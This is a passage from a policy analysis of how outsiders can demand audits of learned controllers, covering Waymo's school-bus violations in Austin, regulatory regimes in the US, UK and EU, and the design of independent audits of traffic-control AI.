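An auditor of a learned controller would need almost exactly these records. The district could have sent Waymo the same list, but Waymo would have been free to ignore it.

In its list, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would have helped to settle the argument about human drivers. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* puts illegal passes of the district's buses by all vehicles at a little over 7,000, apparently per year. That is about 194 a week over a 36-week school year. The district's letter put Waymo's average at 1.5 a week, or 0.8% of the total. Waymo's cars therefore broke the rule less often than other vehicles only if they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that came upon a stopped bus. The district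 could not work out a rate from the 19 videos it had.

According to Waymo's recall report, the company's cars had long used a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on. An audit in July would probably have missed the problem, because the feature had caused no such trouble before the release. A rule that treated only changes to the feature itself as material would not have covered the release either.

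It is unclear how much of the response the district caused. Waymo says its engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. The committee approved the fix the day after the district's first letter, but the work had evidently begun earlier. The district probably had more influence on the formal recall, which Waymo's board approved eight days after NHTSA had asked about it in an email that focused on the district's complaint.

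### After the fix

The district reported another violation on December 1, according to a Reuters story in the AI Incident Database. Every affected car had the update by then. Waymo met with the district and worked with it to collect data on buses' light patterns. The company told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement".

An incident on January 12 appears to have had a different cause from the one in the recall report. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause, but the car seems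 to have passed the bus because the assistant gave a wrong answer to a sensible question. Someone who audited only the learned parts of the system would have missed the assistant's error.

The NTSB's investigation gave the district its strongest formal position. The NTSB opened a case even though no crash had occurred, and it made the district a party alongside Waymo. The district's staff can therefore take part in the fact-finding, and the district can petition for reconsideration. The district was not entitled to this role. Atlanta's public schools had recorded six violations but were not among the parties that the NTSB named in March 2026.

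In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether their recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026), which is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time. More than a year after the district's first letter, NHTSA was still trying to establish whether the fix had been adequate.

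### The rules in late 2026

Several sets of rules now cover automated vehicles once they are on the road. Under nearly all of them, outsiders can supply information, but an official decides whether to examine anything.

| Rule or action | What it does | Who can start an examination |
|---|---|---|
| US federal crash reporting | Companies report certain crashes to NHTSA | NHTSA |
| NHTSA's July 2026 demand | Developers must present ways to stop interfering with emergency services | NHTSA |
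| California's notices of noncompliance | Police notify a company that its driverless car broke a traffic law, and the company informs the DMV | The DMV, though any officer can put a case before it |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government monitors performance, and inspectors investigate incidents without assigning blame | The government and its inspectors |
| UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Authorities audit a manufacturer's safety management, and the manufacturer reports safety problems in service | The authorities |

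Crash reporting gets information to regulators quickly after a crash. On January 23, 2026, the day the NTSB opened its Austin case, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, and the agency opened an investigation. But a car that passes a school bus without touching anyone need not appear in these reports, so NHTSA had to ask Waymo separately for video of incidents that the company had no duty to report.

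The company also writes its own crash reports. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty because its reports on the San Francisco crash had left out that its car dragged a pedestrian.

The July 2026 demand concerned self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, a problem San Francisco's firefighters were already recording three years earlier. Reuters' *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* (2026) quotes a letter in which the head of NHTSA told the industry there was a "clear pattern" of such interference, including cars that drove into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. He planned to meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. Fire departments had supplied much of the early evidence, but this exchange was between the regulator and the companies.

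California introduced its notices of noncompliance in July 2026 because its traffic law was written for cars with a driver to ticket. The notices let local police formally report violations to the DMV. If a city's officers issued forty notices at one junction, the city would have a good record of a fault, but the DMV would still decide what to do about it. Residents can't issue notices.

California's DMV can act quickly. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of them had just driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101, and another had apparently tried to bypass a police traffic break. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets,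 although the order covered only California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Austin had asked for a narrower restriction on where and when the cars drove, but did not get it despite a year of letters, videos and fines.

Britain gives local bodies more power over whether a service can start. The government can't issue a permit for a driverless service that resembles a taxi without the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. Once a vehicle is in use, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies on national monitoring and inspectors, and it gives neither councils nor residents the power to require an investigation. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have no track record yet.

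The UN and EU rules come closest to a system audit because they cover the manufacturer's management processes as well as the vehicle. An authority checks how the company identifies hazards, controls software changes and learns from incidents. UN Regulation 157 applies to automated lane keeping, and the EU regulation applies to fully automated vehicles. In the EU, a complaint can also give an authority reason to evaluate a vehicle that may pose a serious risk. Outsiders can use this to prompt an evaluation, but the authority decides whether the complaint is reason enough, much as NHTSA does with a defect petition.

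### Whom publicity helps

In Austin, publicity and informal pressure achieved a fair part of what an audit right would have. A news report started the federal investigation, and the district's evidence widened it. NHTSA obtained records that the district could not have compelled Waymo to hand over. Waymo fixed at least one fault and filed a recall, even though no statute let a school district demand an examination.

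However, the district had unusual advantages. It had cameras on every bus, its own police force and a legal department. State law made the conduct an offence, so nobody had to argue that it was harmful. The people in danger were children, and the cars belonged to one easily recognised company that sells rides to the public and wants to expand.

Other school districts may have the same problem without knowing it. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, says that most cases go unrecorded, including in places without cameras on their buses. He can't prove this without footage from those places, but Austin's own drivers had noticed nothing worth reporting, so a lack of driver reports elsewhere is weak evidence that the problem is absent.

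Publicity would help the people around the freeway exit in the Reward Report much less. A video from Emeryville would show only a truck driving legally down a street, and delayed drivers would have nothing to film. Homeless pedestrians could film a near miss, but reporters and lawyers might be slow to respond. Regulators who rely on videos will also tend to examine dramatic failures before common ones.

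A city's size doesn't guarantee it influence either. San Diego is one of the largest cities in the country, but like anyone else, it could only ask for control. In September 2026 its council voted unanimously to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). In November, after an incident at a trolley station, local transport officials were still calling for more control, Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*.

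### The case against local control

States and operators have good reasons to resist what San Diego wants. A single ride can pass through several cities, and a car that had to follow different rules in each would be harder to design and perhaps less safe. Few cities employ engineers who could evaluate a driving system. Some also have interests of their own, because their bus services lose passengers to robotaxis or because taxi drivers vote in their elections.

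Delay can also lead to deaths. Waymo told The Independent that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks would predict. This is the company's own figure, but if the true advantage were even a quarter of that, a city that kept the cars out for a year would have injuries it could have avoided. The average is weak evidence about how the cars behave around school buses, though, because a car can be much safer than a human driver overall and still be worse in one situation.

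Most of these arguments concern the power to ban or restrict the cars. They are weaker against a power to demand an audit, because an audit leaves the cars running under the same rules everywhere. The objection about duplicated work still applies. Waymo operates in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), and 15 separate audits of nearly identical software would waste a lot of engineers' time.

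A state or federal regulator could avoid this by collecting local demands and ordering one examination of the shared software. This could work because all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the same fault, so Austin's videos were also evidence about cars in Atlanta. Local conditions, such as the light patterns on a particular district's buses, would still need separate attention. California could let the DMV keep its exclusive power to bar cars from a freeway but require it to obtain the company's data and give a reasoned answer when a fire chief reports the same fault a second time.

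## What AI and platform laws allow outsiders to demand

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the EU's general law on AI, would give a European fire chief with the same complaint little help, because most of it doesn't apply directly to cars. It does cover some other learned controllers. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it. Outsiders can also use EU laws on platforms and personal data, and a few American laws, to prompt an examination.

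### Complaints under the AI Act

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded*, people who complain under the Act don't seem to need legal standing or proof of damage. Organisations can complain in their own name, so a truckers' association and a clean-air group could both complain about the same controller.

However, the complaint has to concern a breach of the AI Act. An operator's failure to keep a required record might be a breach, but trucks on a residential street are not. Under the text of Article 85 on ai-act-law.eu, authorities must take complaints into account in their surveillance work and handle them under their own procedures. The article sets no deadline and doesn't require the authority to give reasons or examine the system. Unless national procedures add something, the complainant has little more than a right to have the complaint considered.

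An authority that takes up a complaint can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The page also calls individuals' complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement. But in April 2026, eight months after the deadline for appointing these authorities, it listed a national contact point for only 8 of the 27 member states, and three of those still awaited final approval.

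The AI Act gives only authorities a right to a reasoned answer. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, directly supervises certain systems, including those that companies build on their own general-purpose models. If a national authority suspects a breach involving such a system, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, then gives the AI Office four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't, but sets no such deadline for reports from the public.

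### Which controllers the Act covers

Carmakers need official approval for each type of vehicle they sell in the EU, and the AI Act lists the laws on this approval in Section B of Annex I. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in products under those laws: the rule that classifies the AI as high-risk, an article on real-world testing, and some closing articles that mostly amend other laws. The right to complain does not apply. Lawmakers expect vehicle rules to adopt equivalent safety requirements in time, but the vehicle authorities described in the previous section will enforce them.

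A controller that is part of the road infrastructure rather than the car falls under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* says the list includes AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category "a narrow gateway" because the Commission's draft guidelines require a system to meet several conditions at once.

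Whether a system has a safety function depends largely on what its provider says it is for. Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The preamble to the 2026 amendments excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as convenience, service efficiency or performance optimisation. The I-24 policy probably has a safety function, since it exists largely to warn drivers about queues. The freeway exit controller earns nearly all its reward for speed, so its provider could describe it as a tool for efficiency.

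That description might not be enough, because a component also counts if its failure would endanger people. A system that recommends how hard cars should brake would probably meet this test. Software that only retimes traffic signals is a harder case because separate hardware usually prevents conflicting green lights, whatever the software does.

Both parts of the definition fit the exit's problem badly. The controller sent trucks towards Emeryville as it had learned to do. It did not malfunction or fail to perform any safety function it had been given. Residents could still argue that the provider had managed foreseeable risks poorly, but they would have to bring a complaint about noise and detours under rules that lawmakers designed mainly for dangerous malfunctions.

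They would also have to wait, because the July amendments postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, though not its general starting date (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the Act, including the right to complain |
| December 2, 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including road traffic |
| August 2, 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |
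| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Someone who complains to a regulator about a traffic controller in December 2026 will therefore have almost no requirement to cite. Controllers already running in December 2027 will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agency that retrains its controller's policy every six weeks would presumably classify the retraining as maintenance rather than a design change. A new reward function looks much more like a design change, but the amendments don't define the boundary between the two.

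### Two protections that leave out infrastructure

Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, normally have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the assessment to identify the groups likely to be affected and the harm they could suffer. It must also set out what the operator will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

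The duty to make this assessment does not extend to critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Freshfields, the exception covers safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A city must therefore make the assessment if it uses AI to decide who gets welfare benefits, but not if it uses AI to run its traffic. If the duty did cover traffic, somebody would have had to list whom the controller at the freeway exit might affect, which is the list that the Reward Report got wrong.

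The right to an explanation has the same exception. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask how a high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly affects them, unless the system is part of critical infrastructure. Drivers and residents lose less from this exception, because a 40 mph sign is hardly a decision about one person. Even a good explanation of why one truck had to slow down would also not show where the other trucks had gone.

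Lawmakers may have left infrastructure out because they saw it as a matter of safety, which engineers can test, rather than individual rights. That view is reasonable for a gas valve but less convincing for a system that divides delay, noise and danger among neighbourhoods. The assessment was the only part of the Act that would have required a public operator to list those neighbourhoods in advance.

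### Tests that a public body can require

The AI Act gives its strongest right to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that their supervisory powers must come from national legislation, so a charity can't qualify, whatever its expertise.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*, such a body can ask the market surveillance authority for any documentation it needs for its work, and the authority must obtain this from the provider or operator if necessary. If the documents are not enough to determine whether somebody has breached fundamental-rights law, the body can send the authority a reasoned request for technical testing of a high-risk system. The authority must then organise the tests "within a reasonable time" and involve the body closely.

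The article gives the authority no general discretion to refuse a valid request. It is therefore the closest the AI Act comes to the right that American miners have, and it has no exception for infrastructure. For example, an equality body might suspect that learned traffic signals make pedestrians in a mostly immigrant district wait longer to cross. It could read the provider's documentation and, if that didn't settle the question, have the signals tested.

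The suspected breach has to concern fundamental rights, though, so a body could not use the article just because a controller caused more crashes. The article also uses the phrase "within a reasonable time", under which the US nuclear regulator took 16 months to answer the Diablo Canyon petition. A test of the software alone might miss effects on streets that the software doesn't observe.

Before the 2026 amendments, a fundamental-rights body could request documentation directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now it has to go through that authority, though it keeps any power it has under other laws to approach companies directly. It can also now request information as well as documents, and its requests are no longer limited to systems on the Annex III list.

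Independent scientists have a separate and weaker role. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a panel of 60 experts that can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at EU level. A simple majority of the panel must support an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission can then choose whether to investigate, according to its *Article 90*. These alerts would not cover a policy trained only to set speed limits, because general-purpose models are those that can do many different tasks, as chatbots do.

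### Yearly audits and research access for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Article 37 lets the company choose its own auditor but not keep the same one for more than ten consecutive years. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises. The auditor then gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each of the company's duties under the law.

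Google Maps is one of these services, though most have nothing to do with roads. If a European road agency blamed a navigation app for trucks on side streets, the app might be subject to a yearly audit while the agency's own controller was not. The auditor checks whether Google has met its duties under the DSA, which include assessing broad risks to society. Residents would gain little from that audit because no outsider can bring it forward or add a question about one street.

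Researchers can choose their own questions. Under Article 40, a national regulator can approve them for access to a platform's internal data if their project would help identify or explain risks to society. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. Each approval covers one project. For a group with the necessary skills, this access comes close to a right to audit.

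Hartmann and colleagues object that these conditions may exclude NGOs and investigative journalists, who did much of the best-known work on harmful algorithms. The DSA does let researchers at non-profit organisations use data that a platform already displays publicly. This data would help them study which videos a service promotes, but not why it promotes them.

Users can also complain to a national regulator, directly or through an organisation they authorise. The regulator must assess the complaint and may pass it to another country's regulator. But only the Commission can enforce the special duties of the largest platforms, including the duty to assess risks, so a complaint about those duties may have to go through two sets of officials before anyone examines the system.

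The first audit reports came out in late 2024, and audits have continued since. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine came two years after the Commission opened the case, which is too long for a researcher studying one election to wait, but it may make other companies more cooperative.

### Complaints through an organisation

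The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives complainants more rights than the AI Act does. A person who believes someone has handled their personal data unlawfully can complain to a data protection authority. The authority must investigate to an appropriate extent and report on progress or the outcome within three months. If it doesn't, the complainant can go to court. The authority can carry out a data protection audit, but it decides whether a complaint calls for one.

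Article 80 lets people authorise a non-profit organisation active in data protection to complain and sue for them. Member states may also allow these organisations to act without anyone's authorisation. These powers address several of the hard cases described earlier, including people too frightened to complain and harms too small for any one person to pursue.

The GDPR covers only personal data, however. The I-24 controller works from radar readings of speed and occupancy, which don't identify anyone. The controller at the freeway exit tracks individual connected cars, so their owners might have a claim. Emeryville's residents would have none, because the controller collects nothing about them. The law fits couriers managed by a delivery platform much better, since the platform records where they go and how fast they ride.

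An organisation can complain under the AI Act without anyone's authorisation, because Article 85 covers legal as well as natural persons. Complaining is therefore easier than under the GDPR, though less useful. The AI Act also allows designated consumer organisations to bring collective lawsuits over breaches that harm consumers. However, people who live beside a road may not count as consumers of its traffic signals, and any such lawsuit would still require a breach.

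### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 offers the best evidence so far of what happens when a legislature requires audits of algorithms and leaves enforcement to a regulator. Since July 2023, employers in the city must have an independent bias audit of certain software before they use it to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must also publish a summary of the results. An applicant can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that an audit is missing, but can't require an audit of anything the law doesn't cover.

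*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the law's audits measure only one kind of bias, a difference in outcomes between groups, and only for race and gender. Software that rejected older or disabled applicants could pass. The researchers checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion in deciding whether their software falls under it. An employer who concludes that a human makes the real decision does not have to publish an audit. The AI Act gives a provider similar discretion in deciding whether its traffic controller has a safety purpose.

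In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 cases of potential non-compliance. The city department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). There may have been a good defence in some of the 17 cases, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

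Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city did little checking on its own initiative and recorded complaints inconsistently. Complaints did not make up for the lack of checks. Applicants often don't know that AI has screened them, particularly when the employer neither discloses it nor publishes an audit, according to a notice from the Comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The employers most likely to be breaking the law are therefore the least likely to attract complaints. The city has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

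Drivers delayed by a learned controller are in much the same position as those applicants, because they blame the traffic rather than the controller. A right to complain would do little for them unless the operator also had to tell them that a controller was in use and what it had been doing.

### Audits of AI developers

The newest American audit laws mostly concern the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of major developers (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In September, California created a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and systems (SB 813) and a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence (AB 1405).

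None of these measures, as reported, lets a community affected by a system start an audit. They could still help indirectly. If California's register attracts auditors who understand learned systems, a city that wins an audit of a traffic controller will be able to hire a qualified one.

### Can an affected group start an audit?

| Law | Who can start something | On what ground | Who decides whether to examine the system |
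|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, complaint | Anyone | Grounds to believe there is a breach of the Act | The market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, testing | A public fundamental-rights body | A possible breach of fundamental rights that documents can't settle | The requesting body, if its request is valid |
| AI Act, expert alert | The scientific panel, by majority | A suspected risk from a general-purpose model | The European Commission |
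| DSA, yearly audit | Nobody; the law sets the date | None needed | The law |
| DSA, data access | Approved researchers | A project on risks to society | A national regulator approves; the researchers then examine |
| DSA, complaint | Users or an organisation they authorise | A suspected breach of the DSA | National regulators or the European Commission |
| GDPR, complaint | People whose data is involved, or an organisation acting for them | Suspected unlawful use of their data | The data protection authority |
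| Local Law 144 | Applicants can report a missing audit | A suspected breach of the law | The city department |
| Illinois audit law | Nobody; audits are annual | None needed | The law |

None of these laws allows a group of residents, drivers or passengers to compel an audit in its own name. The Platform Work Directive involves workers' representatives in scheduled evaluations, but they can't require one ahead of schedule. If Emeryville were in the EU, its residents' best option would be to persuade an equality body that the detour was discriminatory, which would be difficult if the trucks disturbed rich and poor streets alike.

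### The case for leaving audits to law and regulators

Regular audits required by law protect people who never complain. Every very large platform is audited yearly even if no one suspects a fault, so the audit doesn't depend on an applicant discovering that a computer rejected her. A regulator can also apply the same criteria to every company, check auditors' qualifications and keep source code confidential.

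Civil society organisations have limited money and tend to spend it where the public is already paying attention. The outside audits that Hartmann and colleagues discuss cover face recognition, YouTube, image generators, hiring, criminal justice and welfare, but not water networks or traffic systems. If only these organisations could start an audit, important infrastructure that attracts little public attention might never get one.

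Outside auditors can also make mistakes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports the idea that outsiders reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that tests that measure what the assessor wants to know are "notoriously difficult" to design. An organisation without the operator's data is more likely to make such mistakes, and a mistaken finding about a traffic controller could lead officials to switch it off even though it prevents crashes.

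### The case for a power of their own

The opposing argument is that lawmakers choose what a scheduled audit tests, so it covers only what they thought of when they wrote the criteria. In New York, they chose race and gender. Hartmann and colleagues give a similar example from face recognition. A US standards agency's regular tests had not measured differences between demographic groups, but an outside study called Gender Shades did, and several companies' products worked better for Black women afterwards.

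Hartmann and colleagues also distrust auditors who are paid by the company they audit. They warn of "audit washing", in which a company uses a favourable report to avoid closer examination. They also warn that companies can learn to satisfy the criteria without changing their conduct. Wirecard, a German payments company, passed several financial audits before investigative journalists exposed its fraud.

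But the journalists had no legal power to demand anything from Wirecard, and the Gender Shades researchers had none over the companies they tested. A defender of regulators could reasonably reply that civil society does well without a formal right. Researchers can send a thousand photographs to a face-recognition service and count the mistakes, and they can create test accounts to see what a video site recommends.

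This reply is much weaker for a controller that runs part of the physical world. Nobody outside Caltrans can create a traffic jam at the exit to see how the policy responds. A volunteer could film the signs on I-24 and compare the posted limits with the traffic, but the film would not show what the policy observed or what a different version would have done. This difficulty may be why infrastructure is missing from the list of outside audits. If so, its absence is a reason to give outsiders more power.

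Hartmann and colleagues want lawmakers to give researchers and civil society access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems under the AI Act, and to extend the DSA's research access to NGOs and investigative journalists. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act's chapter on market surveillance changed public bodies' access but added none for researchers or NGOs. Access would be enough for an organisation with its own engineers, but a residents' association would not know how to examine a reward function and would need somebody to carry out the audit for it.

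The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because an outsider can choose what to examine and leave the examination to a regulator. Article 77 of the AI Act already works this way for fundamental rights. EU lawmakers could let city councils and recognised organisations make the same reasoned request for testing, and could add safety problems and large unexplained changes in traffic to the grounds. The market surveillance authority would still hold the source code, which should satisfy most operators worried about secrecy. It is unclear whether the authorities could cope, since each would need staff who understand both machine learning and traffic, and many had trouble appointing even a contact point on time.

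## Carrying out the audit and acting on it

In 2000 the Minnesota legislature ordered the state's Department of Transportation (MnDOT) to turn off its ramp meters, the signals that control how fast cars can join a freeway, and measure the effect. MnDOT had about 430 meters in operation around Minneapolis and St Paul, and some drivers doubted that they were worth the wait. According to streets.mn's *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (2014), MnDOT had resisted outside analysis and had tried to avoid a shutdown by commissioning three university studies, which relied on simulations, comparisons between cities and existing data.

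The meter case is a useful guide to what has to happen after somebody accepts a demand, because it ran from a public complaint to a changed system and a second evaluation. However, the meters were not learned controllers, and a legislature has more authority than two residents do.

### Turning a complaint into questions

Nobody can test a complaint like "the trucks keep us awake" until someone decides which streets and vehicles to count and what to compare them with. Those choices can determine the outcome. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit of its own product and controlled the scope. The auditors reviewed the documentation for one of its assessments but did not independently evaluate its data or models. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped frame the questions its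 auditors asked.

Raji and colleagues recommend narrow questions, tied to existing law where possible. An auditor might ask whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. The detour through Emeryville may not have broken any law, so an auditor there would have to ask about a measured change, such as a change in the number of trucks on a named street at night.

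In Minnesota, MnDOT set up two committees to represent the public, and they had a say in choosing the consultants, in the work plan and in what to measure, according to Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001). The $651,600 study covered four freeway corridors and several roads running parallel to them. With the meters off, freeway traffic fell by 9%, but traffic on the parallel roads didn't change significantly. The consultants thought the missing cars had probably moved to other times of day and to local streets outside the study. Their final report notes that people reported more traffic on roads the evaluation had not covered, but the study could not confirm this.

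Requesters should have a say in where the auditor looks. The auditor could draft the questions, invite comments from the requester and the operator, and give written reasons for leaving out anything the requester proposed. Whoever accepted the demand could settle disputes. But requesters shouldn't choose the methods or approve the findings, because they, like the operator, have a stake in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of audits for the leading AI companies in which a company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The same rule could apply to requesters.

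### Choosing and paying the auditor

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, describes a trial that put 233 of 473 factories under different rules. Auditors were assigned to those factories at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies rechecked some of their reports, and in the second year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

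Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors under the old rules systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. Auditors under the new rules reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. This is unusually strong evidence, but the trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it doesn't show that pooled payment would be enough on its own.

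Other research that Raji and colleagues review is mostly consistent with this. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. Emissions-testing stations with other services to sell were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. The evidence that rotating auditors helps is mixed, because a new auditor also knows less about the business.

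A traffic consultancy could easily face such a conflict, since it may audit Caltrans in spring and bid for a Caltrans contract in autumn. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. For road agencies, barring the auditor from other contracts with the operator for a year or two before and after the audit would be more effective, though it might leave few qualified firms in a small state.

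If the operator chooses and pays the auditor, the audit can start quickly, but the auditor's next job may depend on a favourable report. A regulator can instead appoint the auditor and bill the operator. This works if the regulator is separate from the operator and has not already approved the controller, since prior approval would give it a reason to hope for a clean result. With pooled funding, every operator pays a levy and an independent body assigns the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also suggest payment by insurers, but they call for research instead of recommending one funding arrangement.

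Pooled funding seems the best choice for audits that outsiders demand, especially when the operator is a public agency with no regulator above it. It need not cost much. In the earlier example with 1,000 controllers, the released records and 46 audits cost about $10.5 million, or $10,500 per controller. Operators of sound systems may resent paying to examine faulty ones.

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems, in areas ranging from organic food to clinical trials. In three of them, a complaint could start an audit, and public officials did the audits in all three. A state could likewise employ its own small team, if it could pay enough to keep machine-learning engineers.

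Auditors need to be competent as well as independent. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made them more consistent. Terzis and colleagues fear that traditional auditing firms will dominate the audits required by European platform law and spread the technical work among subcontractors on tight timelines. If an audit of the freeway controller were divided this way, the engineer who tests the policy might never meet the one who counts the trucks, even though they need to talk to each other.

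### Saving the evidence

Caltrans agreed to retrain the freeway controller after every regular meeting. If it kept to that schedule, at least four policies had run by the emergency meeting in June: the original and one after each meeting in February, April and May. An auditor given only the current policy in August could not tell which policy had slowed the trucks.

The duty to preserve evidence should begin when the operator receives the demand, before anyone has chosen an auditor. The operator would have to keep every policy it has run, with the dates, the reward function, simulator and training data behind each one, and the logs of what it observed and recommended. Storing all this costs little compared with an audit.

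Some of the evidence is in the connected cars, whose own software determines whether they follow the policy's recommendations. If a car braked in front of a truck, it may have been following a recommendation, or the carmaker's software may have braked independently. Only the car's records can show which happened, so the duty must also apply to the operator's suppliers and partners.

### What each kind of access can show

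*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes the main kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor can only give the system inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the system's internal workings, and outside-the-box access provides surrounding material such as code, training data and internal test results. An audit of a traffic controller also needs measurements from the road.

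| Access | What the auditor gets at the freeway exit | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The policy's recommendations for any traffic the auditor describes | Whether the policy reacts differently to a heavy vehicle in the cases tested | That it never does so in other cases, or why it does |
| White-box | The numbers inside the policy's neural network | Which inputs change its recommendations most, and whether it registers heavy vehicles at all | What drivers do in response |
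| Outside-the-box | The reward function and its changes, the simulator, training data and internal tests | Which design decision probably caused a fault, and who knew about it | Whether the policy on the road behaves as the documents describe |
| Road measurements | Truck counts, travel times and noise | Whether anything changed for residents and drivers | The cause, without a good comparison |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the system under audit. The paper adds that the results will match how the system behaves in practice. That is true of a system that answers one question at a time, but only partly true of a controller, whose actions change what it observes next.

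An auditor can replay a recorded incident by feeding the policy the observations from that morning and checking that it makes the recommendations in the log. A match confirms that the saved policy is the one that ran. The freeway policy chooses its recommendations partly at random, so an exact match also requires the random numbers it used. The auditor can then alter one moment, for instance by replacing the car behind with a slow truck, and see how the recommendation changes. But the recording is no longer valid a second later, because the traffic would have reacted to the new recommendation, so testing anything longer requires a simulation.

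A simulation is unreliable if its simulated drivers don't represent the real ones. Gilbert and colleagues fitted theirs to typical traffic on that stretch of freeway. If typical traffic meant cars, the controller could pass a test with those drivers however badly it treated trucks. The auditor therefore needs to be able to change the simulator as well as run it.

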